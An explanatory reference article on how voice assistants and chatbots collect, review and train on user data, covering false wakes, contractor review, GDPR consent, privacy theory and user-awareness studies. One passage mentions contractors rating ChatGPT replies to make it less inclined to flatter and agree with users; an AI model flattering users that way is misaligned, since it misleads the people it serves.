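# Can people control the AI systems trained on their data?

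## What happens to the words people give a voice assistant or chatbot?

Voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, are programs on smart speakers and phones that answer spoken requests. Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer typed messages, and many also accept speech, images and files. Both rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Some of the most useful examples come from users, so companies keep part of what users say and type, pay workers to review some of it, and use it to improve the system.

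Anyone whose speech, text, images or behaviour ends up in such a collection of examples is a data supplier, whether or not they hold an account. A data supplier might want control over what a company takes, how the company uses it, or the system that results. These kinds of control are easier to tell apart after following a single request from the kitchen to the finished system.

### A spoken request

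When someone asks an Amazon Echo speaker for the weather, its microphone is already on. The device stores only the last moment of sound, which it continually overwrites, and compares it with the acoustic pattern of the wake word (usually "Alexa") that makes the assistant start recording. According to Amazon's customer FAQ, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, no audio leaves the device until it detects a match or someone presses a button.

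When the device finds a match, a light turns blue and the device begins streaming sound to Amazon's servers, including a fraction of a second of buffered audio from before the wake word. The servers then run a second, more powerful check for the wake word. If they don't find it, Alexa stops processing the audio and closes the stream, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Otherwise, the stream continues until the software determines that the request is over. Joining Alexa+, the newest version, turns on Follow Up Mode for compatible devices, which lets customers keep talking without repeating the wake word.

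When a customer asks Amazon's voice assistant about the weather, the software converts the audio into text, works out the request, and replies with a forecast. This creates a recording and a transcript, both linked to the customer's account. Even if the customer tells Amazon not to save voice recordings, the company keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in the conversation.

A small sample of recordings then goes to human reviewers, who label it, which means attaching the right answer to each example. In an example from Amazon, a reviewer notices that Alexa mistook a question about Austin for one about Boston. *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, a July 2019 report by the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS, describes the work in more detail. Its reporters heard more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings. Software had drafted a transcript of each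 clip, and a worker corrected it, including coughs and pauses. The worker also noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, and looked up unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook to check the spelling. Google had replaced the user's name with a serial number, but a worker who has looked up a street and a surname often knows who is speaking.

### From the record to the model

A labelled clip is a sound paired with the words that belong to it. Training uses these pairs to improve a model, which is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The model combines the sound of a request with its weights to produce a probability for each possible transcript. Training adjusts the weights so that the model better fits a body of data.

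Take the Austin request again, with invented numbers. The model gives "Boston" a probability of 0.6 and "Austin" 0.4, and the reviewer has marked the clip as Austin. The training program measures the error, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so here −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. It then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and moves the weight a tiny step the other way:

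new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

Afterwards, the probability of "Austin" might be 0.41 and the error 0.89. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples, and every step changes the same set of weights.

A stored recording is a file with an identifier, which a company can look up, copy or delete. A trained model is a list of numbers, called weights, that all the training examples shaped together, and no weight is set aside for one customer's question. Deleting the recording doesn't change the weights. Amazon tells customers that it may "continue to retain and use the systems trained on your data" after it has deleted the data. Models sometimes memorise examples closely enough to reproduce them, however, which makes the distinction less clear.

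Companies could train on data other than their customers' requests. Richard Ford, then chief scientist at the security firm Forcepoint, quoted in *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I.* (Newcomb, 2019), pointed out that Amazon could pay volunteers. But he thought that realistic data probably had to come from real use, with its barking dogs and people who change their minds mid-sentence. Amazon makes a similar argument about accents and dialects. These are fair arguments about accuracy, but they don't settle whether companies need recordings from people who never volunteered.

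### Recordings nobody asked for

A false wake is a recording that starts by mistake, when no one has said the wake word. The name "Alex" can cause one, or an "Alexa" spoken on television. The clearest figures come from a lawsuit that Alexa owners and people who live with them brought against Amazon. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Robert Lasnik wrote that an Alexa device makes approximately 2.4 million wake-or-don't-wake decisions every month, and gets about one in a million wrong by waking when it should not:

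2,400,000 decisions × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes per device per month

The device decides whether it has heard its wake word roughly once a second, or about 2.6 million times a month, so even its very low error rate produces nearly 30 unintended recordings a year in one home. The plaintiffs' evidence similarly put false wakes at one to three per device per month, and at hundreds of millions in total since Alexa's launch. Amazon internally described false wakes as "exceedingly rare" but declined to call them "very rare" in public, because most people will eventually experience one.

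The judge also gave the rate as about one in every 100 recordings. Together, the two rates imply about 240 recordings a month from an average device, or eight a day, which is believable for a household that uses its speaker for timers and music. Households that often say "Alexa" or a similar word, because a daughter has that name or the family owns a Lexus, will have many more accidental recordings. Other companies' speakers have the same problem. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers with television shows, news and other everyday audio, and found hundreds of sounds that activated them by mistake. The study shows how easily this happens, but it doesn't measure how often it happens in an ordinary home.

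Some mistaken recordings remain after Amazon's second check in the cloud, since the company tells customers that they can find and delete false-wake audio in their history. Such recordings may also be more common among the clips that workers hear than among recordings in general. Of the thousand or so Google clips that VRT NWS obtained, 153, or about 15 percent, came from conversations in which nobody had clearly given the command. The comparison with Amazon's 1 percent is loose, because the company and the year differ and the Google clips were leaked. But VRT NWS also reported that Google sent its workers commands that the software had trouble analysing, and an accidental recording of a bedroom conversation would fit that description well.

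### A chatbot message

A typed message needs no wake word, and hardly anyone sends one by accident, but the company receives a broader range of data. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), user content includes prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from any other services the user has connected. The model generates its reply on OpenAI's servers, and its weights do not change while the person types. When ChatGPT appears to remember someone from last week, it is drawing on saved notes or earlier chats. Training on a conversation is a separate process that happens later, if it happens at all.

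OpenAI keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. These include chats kept for security or legal reasons, and chats that the company has already de-identified, by removing details that tie them to a person, and detached from the account for use in improving its models. OpenAI may train on what people type unless they opt out. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) point out in *Position* that even after opting out, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can make the whole conversation available for training. Alexa has a rough equivalent. If a customer says "Alexa, report an issue", Amazon keeps a copy of the related transcript even if the customer later deletes the original.

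Human review also serves a different purpose for chatbots than for voice assistants. VRT NWS found that Google cared about how people spoke and had little interest in what they said. Chatbot reviewers usually have to judge the quality of an answer, so they must read the question and often the earlier conversation, including any private details. Developers then use the ratings to adjust the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce replies like the highly rated ones.

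### Whose words they are

Both account holders and their children supply data, but only the account holder sees the settings. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, reached a settlement with Amazon over children's Alexa recordings and the company's failures to delete them. When announcing the settlement, the FTC said more than 800,000 children used Alexa through their own profiles, each linked to a parent's. Children's speech differs markedly from adults', so those recordings were valuable for training. OpenAI does not direct its services to children under 13 or knowingly collect their data, but a child can still type into a parent's account.

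Voice assistants also record people other than the one who registered the device. When VRT NWS played recordings to families in Flanders, a couple from Waasmunster recognised their son and their grandchild. Several plaintiffs in the Alexa lawsuit had never registered a device themselves, but their partners had.

Chatbots also affect people who are only mentioned in conversations. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to help a friend through a divorce shares the friend's story, and the friend has no account through which to object. Removing the user's name from the chat does little to protect the friend if the details are recognisable. OpenAI's contacts feature similarly lets users upload their phone's address book, including details of people who have never used the service. OpenAI notifies the user if any of them later sign up.

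### The people who listen and read

Before April 2019, few Amazon customers knew that workers reviewed Alexa recordings. That month, Bloomberg's *Amazon confirms it is listening to “extremely small sample”* reported that thousands of workers, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania, transcribed and annotated the recordings. Two reviewers in Bucharest said that one person could review up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. Amazon said the employees could not identify customers, but Bloomberg found that some could see a first name and a location. The FTC later alleged that for at least a year Amazon had given 30,000 employees access to voice recordings, including many who had no business need for it.

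VRT NWS's report on Google followed in July. Soon afterwards, a contractor told *The Guardian* that Siri reviewers regularly heard medical details, drug deals and people having sex. *MIT Technology Review* noted that Apple's users could avoid the review only by giving up Siri.

All three companies changed their practices within months, some more than others. Amazon let customers opt out of human review and added a notice to the Alexa app, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Gives Option to Disable Human Review on Alexa* (2019), but review continued for everyone who did not opt out. Google paused its programme worldwide. In *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*, it apologised and promised not to review any existing user's audio until that person had reconfirmed the setting. Apple made the strongest changes to its handling of audio. Under *Improving Siri's privacy protections*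 (2019), it stopped keeping recordings by default, asked people to opt in before it used them, and allowed only its own employees to listen. It still used computer-generated transcripts from everyone.

Google and Apple both say they review about 0.2 percent or less of audio recordings. At the 240 recordings a month implied by the Alexa figures, a random sample of 0.2 percent would include nearly six clips a year from an average device. Amazon has never given its own percentage, so this is only a guide to scale.

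Contractors also read some chatbot conversations. In August 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reported that contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots were seeing people's real names and other personal details. On September 14, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. Part of their task was to make the chatbot less inclined to flatter and agree with its users.

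The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI said that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's saved memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows how the person has used the chatbot before and where they may live. An Alexa reviewer in 2019 typically had a short clip and perhaps a first name. A full conversation with a memory summary could tell a stranger far more, even without a name.

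Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have the relevant setting on, after removing account identifiers, and Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. When Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it told users that people review chats, the company did not answer. After the story appeared, it pointed to a help page. Cox also asked someone who works with the prompts whether ChatGPT users know that people are reading their chats. "No," the person said. "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing them.

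## What would count as meaningful control?

ChatGPT users who don't know that contractors read some conversations can't decide whether to allow it. Telling them would help, but they would still have little control if they could refuse only by quitting ChatGPT, or if OpenAI couldn't undo what it had already done with their chats. Legal scholars and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what else control requires, and about whether control is the right goal.

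### Privacy as control

In the late 1960s, American scholars began to define privacy as a form of control. In 1967 Alan Westin defined it as people's claim to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. A year later Charles Fried called it "the control we have over information about ourselves". *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2024) describes how lawmakers took up the idea. In 1973 a US government committee declared that people should have a say in what goes into a record about them and how others use it. American laws then generally gave people rights to learn what data an organisation holds about them, to see it and to correct it. European laws added rights to have data erased and to object to its use.

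These rights work best for records that concern one person and sit in a known place, such as a credit file or a voice recording in an Amazon account. A trained model, however, has no separate part that belongs to one person.

### Consent in European law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines consent in Article 4(11) as agreement that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. An opt-in can meet this definition because the company uses no data until the person agrees. An opt-out lets the company use the data until the person objects, and doing nothing doesn't count as consent, so a company that relies on an opt-out needs one of the GDPR's five other legal grounds, such as legitimate interest.

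Article 7 also requires the company to be able to demonstrate that the person consented, and its request must be distinct from other matters in the same document. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Anyone judging whether consent was free must closely consider whether the company made its service conditional on consent to a use of data that the service didn't need.

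The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, illustrates that last point with two examples in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). In the first, a photo-editing app won't run unless its users let it track their location and use the data for advertising. Editing a photo requires neither, so their consent isn't free. In the second, an employer asks staff whether a film crew may film them at work, and gives anyone who refuses an equivalent desk elsewhere. Their consent can be free, because those who refuse are no worse off. Apple's customers in 2019 were closer to the photo app's users, because they could avoid human review of Siri recordings only by giving up Siri.

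Consent must also be specific, and one spoken request can serve several purposes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) list four common ones: carrying out the request, improving the machine learning model, identifying the speaker by voice, and building a profile for personalised content or advertising. A company doesn't need prior consent to store or access data on the device to carry out the request. It needs consent to do so for the other three purposes, so asking for the weather doesn't count as agreeing to help train the model.

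Article 7 of the GDPR has an important gap for AI, because withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. If a company trains a model on a customer's recording with valid consent on Monday, and the customer withdraws consent on Tuesday, Monday's training remains lawful. The withdrawal stops further use of the recording but may not affect the model.

### Too many choices

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) argued that people cannot control their privacy one choice at a time. The law gives people rights, leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits, and then treats their consent as permission for nearly anything. Research on decision-making shows that people are bad at judging these costs, but Solove is more concerned about structural problems, which would prevent even a well-informed and perfectly rational person from managing their privacy this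 way.

One structural problem is scale, because too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each one separately. A single household may have a speaker, several phones, a television and a doorbell camera, from companies with different policies and settings. Another problem is aggregation, in which harmless pieces of data become revealing in combination. A question about a pharmacy's opening hours gives little away, but someone who also had a record of a 3 a.m. alarm and a request for directions to a hospital could guess at an illness. The person who asked about the pharmacy had no way to weigh that risk when asking.

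Solove argued that if the law simply decided for people, it would deny them the choice, a problem he called the "consent dilemma". He instead proposed that people manage their privacy selectively, and that the law focus more on later uses of data and set more substantive rules.

His position has since hardened. Solove and Hartzog call individual control "a dead end" and want the law to restrain companies directly, for instance by forbidding them to act against the interests of people who trust them with data. They argue partly that people who are given control will immediately give it up, and illustrate this with Kafka's characters, who submit to authority even when it harms them. Fiction is weak evidence for that claim, and the problem of scale is a better reason to doubt individual control.

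Their argument about AI is stronger. Developers build models from patterns in data about millions of people, then apply them to someone new. A woman who has never let a company keep anything she said can still face a decision based on what other people said. Control over her own data doesn't protect her from that, but it can keep strangers from listening to her bedroom conversations. For that, it is enough that the company keeps no recordings of them, whatever other people decide about their own data.

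### Norms in place of choices

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum doesn't think control is the right starting point. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she proposed that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015) breaks such a norm into three parts: the actors (the person the information concerns, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it passes. When a mortgage applicant signs a waiver letting a credit bureau send their credit report to the bank, the transmission principle is the applicant's signed permission. Other information passes in confidence between friends, or because the law requires it. Control by the person concerned is one such principle among many, so Nissenbaum considers it a mistake to treat control as the whole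 of privacy.

On this view, the Google worker who heard a couple's bedroom conversation was the wrong recipient, whether or not the couple had accepted the terms of service. Unlike consent, the norm protects children and visitors who never see a settings page. It also reduces the burden that worries Solove. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies can't fix a system that expects people to understand every relevant fact when they agree.

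New technology is difficult for Nissenbaum's theory because some flows of information are so new that no norm exists for them. She accepts this, and also that explicit norms cover only a fraction of everyday flows. Her answer is to compare the new flow with the old one, asking whether it harms the people involved, whether it is fair, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. A secret ballot, for example, protects the voter from intimidation and also protects democracy. People don't agree on the answers when recordings of kitchen conversations are used to train speech recognition. Some customers see this as a fair exchange for a better assistant, and others find it intrusive.

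If custom decides such cases, the companies have an advantage because they create the custom. In a 2011 comment that Nissenbaum quotes, Google argued that new internet services drive "equally rapid shifts in consumer expectations". Nissenbaum warns that if a company's business model defines what is appropriate, the company can justify any practice that serves its purposes.

Control still matters when people disagree about a norm, because the ability to refuse protects those whose view hasn't prevailed, and their refusals are evidence about what the norm should be. Nissenbaum's theory allows for this, since the speaker's permission can itself be the right transmission principle. Norms are still needed when nobody can ask the person, or when there are too many questions for them to answer.

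### What there is to control

A data supplier could have control at four stages, and having it at one doesn't guarantee it at the others. Control over data covers what a company records, how long it keeps the recording and who hears it. Control over training covers whether the company may use the recording to adjust a model's weights. Control over outputs covers what the finished model may produce from what it has learned. Control over purpose covers which products the model goes into and what they are for.

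Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, make a similar division for musicians, illustrators and other creative workers, who could give or refuse consent at three points: training, inference (running the finished model on a new request) and dissemination (sharing the result). Consent to training is all or nothing, because once a developer has trained on a song, the musician has no direct way to limit where, how or for how long anyone uses the model. Developers can also train later models on the first model's output, and by then nobody can trace the musician's contribution.

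The researchers, who work at Sony AI, therefore propose checking consent at inference as well. Before generating anything, software would look up each named artist or work in a registry of permissions, and anything missing from the registry could not be used. In their example, a user asks for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. Grimes's voice is listed in the registry as available for people's own original material, but not for someone else's song, so the software refuses.

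The proposal suits people whose names appear in requests, but most people who supply data aren't in that position. Someone whose mumbled "Austin" helped a speech recogniser tell two cities apart has no comparable chance to refuse, because the clip slightly changes every later transcription without being recognisable in any of them. For ordinary users, control over outputs matters mainly when a model reproduces something they said or imitates their voice. Hutiri and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet established how accurately software could carry out these checks.

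Purpose is the hardest stage for an individual to influence. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that most users have relatively little influence over the design of the systems they use. Users can personalise a chatbot's memory, but that changes only their own experience. Some people affected by these systems aren't users, such as patients whose doctors use a language model to take notes.

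### The five conditions

This reference uses its own list of five conditions for meaningful control. No law or single author sets them out in this form.

1. Knowledge: people know what a company takes from them, who may hear or read it, and whether the company will train on it.
2. Free choice: people can refuse without losing anything that doesn't depend on that use of their data, and silence doesn't count as agreement.
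3. Effective withdrawal: people can change their minds as easily as they agreed, and the change applies to copies, transcripts and trained models as well as to the original recording.
4. Verification: people, or someone independent acting for them, can check that the company did what it promised.
5. A say in what the system is for: the people who supply the data or live with the system can influence its purposes, including purposes that the company adds later.

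The knowledge requirement comes from the word "informed" in the GDPR's definition of consent, and is harder to meet when the request and the answer are both spoken. Informing people would be worthwhile even if consent could not be made to work, as Susser (2019) argues about privacy disclosures in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*. Journalists and regulators can act on a notice that customers never read.

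The criterion of free choice comes from the GDPR and the EDPB's examples. Solove's problem of scale is also a reason to care about defaults, because a setting that protects only people who find it will miss most of those who are too busy to look.

Effective withdrawal starts from Article 7 but asks for more, because the law's version can leave a trained model untouched.

The company's duty to demonstrate consent provides a partial basis for verification. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* goes further, saying that people must be able to check that assistants respect their preferences. The FTC's case over recordings that Amazon had failed to delete is one good reason not to rely on promises. Hutiri and colleagues report that researchers found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset for training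 AI on images and text.

The idea that meaningful control includes a say in the system's purpose comes from critics of individual control. If a model affects people who supplied none of its data, their privacy settings can't protect them. Nissenbaum also complains that a company can choose any purpose it likes, in which case limiting it to its stated purposes achieves little.

### A guest's remark

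Suppose a dinner guest says, "Alex starts chemotherapy on Thursday," near the host's Echo speaker. The speaker mistakes "Alex" for its wake word and starts recording, and a second check on Amazon's servers misses the error. The guest is a bystander, meaning someone recorded by another person's device.

The guest probably doesn't know they were recorded. The speaker shows a blue light, but the guest may have their back to it or not know what it means. Under the EDPB's voice assistant guidelines, companies must inform users when they set up the assistant or first use it, which helps the host but not the guest. The host could find the clip in the account's history but has no particular reason to look. The knowledge condition would be met only if the speaker made the recording obvious to everyone in the room or someone told the guest afterwards.

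The guest hasn't made a choice either. They were speaking to a friend, which is neither a statement of agreement nor an affirmative action, and Licks Legal, a law firm, reads the guidelines as ruling out accidental activation as valid consent. The host can't consent for them. According to Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants*, which summarises the draft version, companies can obtain consent only from registered users, and for anyone else they should only carry out commands. The final guidelines add that a company that becomes aware of an accidental recording must have a valid legal basis for each use of it, or delete it. Their example of how a company might become aware is quality review, so the person most likely to notice that the guest never agreed to a recording may be a worker listening to it.

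Suppose the host does find the clip, and the guest asks for its removal. The host can delete the audio and the transcript, but if Amazon has already trained on the clip, the model's weights keep whatever small effect it had. If the guest wants to keep Alex's illness private, deleting every copy is nearly enough, unless the model has memorised the remark. If they object to having helped build the product at all, deletion isn't enough.

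The guest can't check any of this. The EDPB recommends that companies confirm, by voice or in writing, when they have dealt with a data rights request. The confirmation would go to the host's account, and both guest and host would have to trust Amazon. An independent auditor with access to Amazon's storage and training records could tell them more.

Even if all of that worked, the guest would have no say in what Amazon does with a speech recogniser built from household conversations. Giving every dinner guest a veto over Amazon's products because of one sentence would be absurd, but guests, children and partners together have a reasonable claim to influence some decisions, such as whether Amazon may train on accidental recordings at all, or whether it may sell the resulting software for monitoring employees' calls. The host can't make those decisions for them by changing a setting.

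## Do people know what they are agreeing to?

The host of that dinner party, unlike the guest, had a chance to find out what they were agreeing to. Researchers can test whether account holders understand what they have accepted by asking them what happens to their data and comparing their answers with what the companies do.

### What speaker owners believed

For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub asked 17 smart-speaker users to keep a diary for a week in July 2017, then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker but decided against it, eight of them because of privacy.

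The users worried less, often for weak reasons. Many thought that storing everything a speaker picked up would take too much space, or that their lives were too dull to interest anyone. Neither belief has much bearing on human review, which needs only a short clip and doesn't depend on the user being interesting.

Few of them used the controls they had. Eleven knew about the button that mutes the microphone, but only two pressed it, one mostly to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Two others discovered the button during the interview and assumed it turned off the sound. Fifteen knew they could replay their recordings, but only one had ever deleted any. Two listened to other people's recordings instead, one to check on house sitters and the other to enjoy the children's questions.

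Eleven of the 17 accepted that they were trading privacy for convenience, many with some resignation. Two had once taken great care to avoid the large technology companies. "It was just too much to fight, and I just gave up," one said. Of the other six, one had never connected the speaker with privacy, and five avoided thinking about it.

A study of seventeen people recruited around one university can show how owners reason, but not how common each belief is. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers in February 2019. The researchers wrote a browser extension that fetched each participant's stored recordings and played five at random, so people judged real clips instead of an abstract idea of "data". The researchers never had access to the audio.

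Amazon and Google then kept recordings indefinitely unless the customer deleted them. Only 48.3 percent of the owners knew this. Another 41.4 percent thought that the companies saved recordings temporarily, 4.3 percent thought that they saved nothing, and the rest weren't sure. Awareness of the controls fell at each step:

| What owners knew or had done | Number out of 116 |
|---|---|
| Knew that they could review past recordings | 51 |
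| Also knew that they could delete them there | 28 |
| Had ever deleted any | 9 |

Most owners (71.7 percent) said they had never had a privacy concern about their speaker. But when owners heard actual clips, they rated permanent storage unacceptable for 47.4 percent of the clips. Nearly two thirds wanted the company to delete recordings after a fixed time, with a median of 28 days. They found review by a human unacceptable for 31.3 percent of clips, about twice the figure for review by a computer. Two months later, Bloomberg revealed that Amazon's workers were already listening to recordings.

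By the end, almost a quarter of participants said they intended to protect their privacy because of something they had learned from the survey. People often don't act on such intentions, but the answers suggest that some participants had been unconcerned because they were uninformed.

Malkin and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and took only people willing to install an extension, which probably excluded some of the most cautious owners. They surveyed only the people who controlled the device, so the figures leave out partners and children, who tend to know less about its settings. The percentages describe 2019, and both companies have changed their deletion controls since then.

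### Longer policies, puzzled readers

Chatbot companies explain how they handle people's data mainly through privacy policies. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), Tao, Pan and colleagues collected 74 versions of these policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 companies in five countries, up to August 2025. They left out the general policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI.

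The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54 percent longer than the average policy for ordinary software in 2019. At 240 words a minute, one of average length takes about 14 minutes to read. Many policies also link to separate documents about training, so a reader who wants to know what happens to a chat has to read those too.

To measure difficulty, the researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

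grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text with 26 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores 15.8, which is university level. The median chatbot policy scored 14.77 in 2023 and 15.74 in 2025, compared with 13.2 for ordinary software in 2019. The formula measures only sentence and word length, not whether a policy is honest or well organised. The researchers also looked for words such as "might" and "sometimes", which leave a company some discretion. In 2025, about 75 percent of sentences contained one, down from 81 percent in 2023 and close to the 72 percent that an earlier study found for ordinary software in 2021.

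The researchers chose an older baseline because many newer software policies also cover AI features. But policies of all kinds may have lengthened since 2019, so some of the gap could have nothing to do with chatbots. Older policies were also vague, and chatbot companies' policies are longer and harder to read without being noticeably more precise.

Surveys of chatbot users also find confusion. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 users in which 7 percent had opted out of training, and many misunderstood what opting out or requesting deletion would do. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports a survey about different privacy controls, taken by people who had confided in chatbots. Of those who saw the training opt-out, 14 percent had used it in such conversations. Participants were also much less willing to use a chatbot that offered this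 opt-out than one that let them delete their data, and their most common concern was confusion about how training works. Some of them may have learned only from the opt-out that the company trained on their conversations.

Distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from using a service. The 300 ChatGPT users surveyed in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) generally had privacy concerns about their conversations and did not believe their chats would stay private, yet most used ChatGPT at least weekly. According to a summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), many people underestimate what chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Discord can access, including deleted messages, and even those who know typically keep using the bots because they are useful.

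### Eight seconds to decide

A company could instead ask for permission aloud when it wants the data. Amazon did this in 2021 for Alexa skills, which are apps that outside developers build for the assistant. Previously, a customer had to open a phone app to let a skill see personal details such as an address or phone number. With what Amazon called "voice-forward consent", a skill could ask for them in conversation.

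In Amazon's sample dialogue, a customer asks an Alexa skill called Ride Hailer for a car. The skill says it needs the customer's name, current location and mobile number to find a ride. Alexa then asks for permission, and the customer can answer "I approve" or "no".

The system is convenient, and the reason for the request is fairly obvious. But Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, argue that it breaks four principles of informed consent:

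- **Freedom from pressure.** If the customer says nothing for about eight seconds, Alexa asks again. The request also comes after the customer has already put effort into the conversation, and a refusal will probably end it. Many people will approve simply to avoid starting again with another skill.
- **Adequate information.** Speech is slow, so Alexa mentions only the skill's name and the data it wants. The customer doesn't learn who developed the skill, or whether approval covers one person or the whole Amazon account. The developer decides how well to explain the purpose.
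- **Withdrawal as easy as consent.** The customer could approve by voice but had no voice command to undo it. The phone app at least shows the permissions in a list, where a customer can later switch them off.
- **Knowing who is asking.** The skill and Alexa's own system speak in the same voice. Customers may think that Amazon vouches for the skill's explanation, and a dishonest skill could imitate the whole permission dialogue without Alexa's involvement.

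The researchers based their argument on Amazon's documentation and earlier research, and did not test whether customers felt rushed. But anyone could check that the design included the time limit, the missing command and the shared voice. Of the three, the missing command most clearly fails the GDPR's standard.

Some remedies are simple. Seymour and colleagues suggest dropping the time limit, adding a spoken way to withdraw consent and checking again weeks later whether the customer still agrees. Others have drawbacks. A separate voice for outside skills might lead people to think they were talking to another assistant. Asking for consent at the moment of need can also push people towards agreement. Research on smartphones suggests that people approve more requests made this way, especially when the justification is poor.

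Seymour, Coté and Such (2023) then consulted experts from universities, industry and the public sector for *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*. One theme of their recommendations was that platforms should ask people to make fewer decisions. Better consent dialogues can't solve Solove's problem of scale if users face a separate one for every skill.

This dialogue did not mention training either. It covered only what Ride Hailer could see, while Amazon addressed its own use of recordings when the customer registered the device.

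### What outsiders had to measure

Customers can consent only to practices they can find out about. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) examines whether Amazon used Alexa requests to choose advertisements, something customers could not see for themselves.

Researchers set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account, browser profile and internet address. Nine represented people with particular interests, such as fashion, pets or religion. On each of these, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in a category and used a computer-generated voice to speak the skills' sample commands. The tenth speaker was a control with no skills. A custom router recorded where the speakers sent data, though encryption hid the contents.

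The researchers then visited 200 websites that reveal how much advertisers bid to show each visitor an advertisement. They did this six times after installing the skills and 25 more times after talking to them. Advertisers tend to bid more when they know something about a visitor, so higher bids for the pet lover, for example, would suggest that information about the requests had reached the advertising system.

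Installing the skills made no discernible difference to bids. After the conversations, bids were significantly higher than the control's for six of the nine interests, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. The median bid for the pet lover was about five times the control's. The highest individual bid was 30 times the control's average, but it came from the health and fitness profile, whose bids as a whole were not significantly higher.

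More direct evidence came from Amazon itself. The researchers requested the data it held on each account, as any customer can, and found advertising interests listed for three of them. Amazon had marked the fashion account as interested in fashion and beauty. It listed electronics and home improvement for the health and fitness account, so its profiling was not always accurate. The researchers concluded that Amazon had at least used records of which skills people used and what they asked for. They did not find that it had used the sound of anyone's voice.

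The researchers searched Amazon's privacy notice and Alexa help pages and found no clear statement of this practice. After they published a draft of their findings, Amazon added one to its Alexa pages. Skill developers disclosed even less. Of the 450 skills, 188 had a working link to a privacy policy, and 129 of those policies mentioned neither Alexa nor Amazon.

The experiment used scripted commands, which differ from ordinary household use, and otherwise empty accounts, which made an effect easier to detect than it would be in a real home. A real customer would have had almost no chance of noticing an effect. One user whom Lau and colleagues interviewed in 2017 had seen no sign that the Echo influenced his advertisements, and most participants in that study disliked the idea that it might. In the 2019 survey, owners rejected the use of their recordings for the company's own promotions in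 nearly half of cases.

A federal court reached a different view of Amazon's policies in 2023. In Gray v. Amazon, it dismissed a claim over the use of Alexa voice data for advertising because the policies allowed for the practice and did not conceal it. An appeals court agreed in 2024. Yet the wording the courts accepted had not made the practice clear to ten researchers who were looking for it.

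### Knowing and still having no say

Some people know what is happening to their data and still can't refuse. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. The paper uses "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the opportunity.

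One of them, whom the researchers call Sabrina, volunteers as a moderator on a website whose discussions AI companies use for training. As a researcher, she understands how this works, while many of her fellow moderators don't. Knowing this gives her no more power than they have, because she can only leave a community she cares about or stay and accept the training. "I'm a reluctant participant in this," she said. Maddie, who works in research at a non-profit, was in much the same position with her published blog posts.

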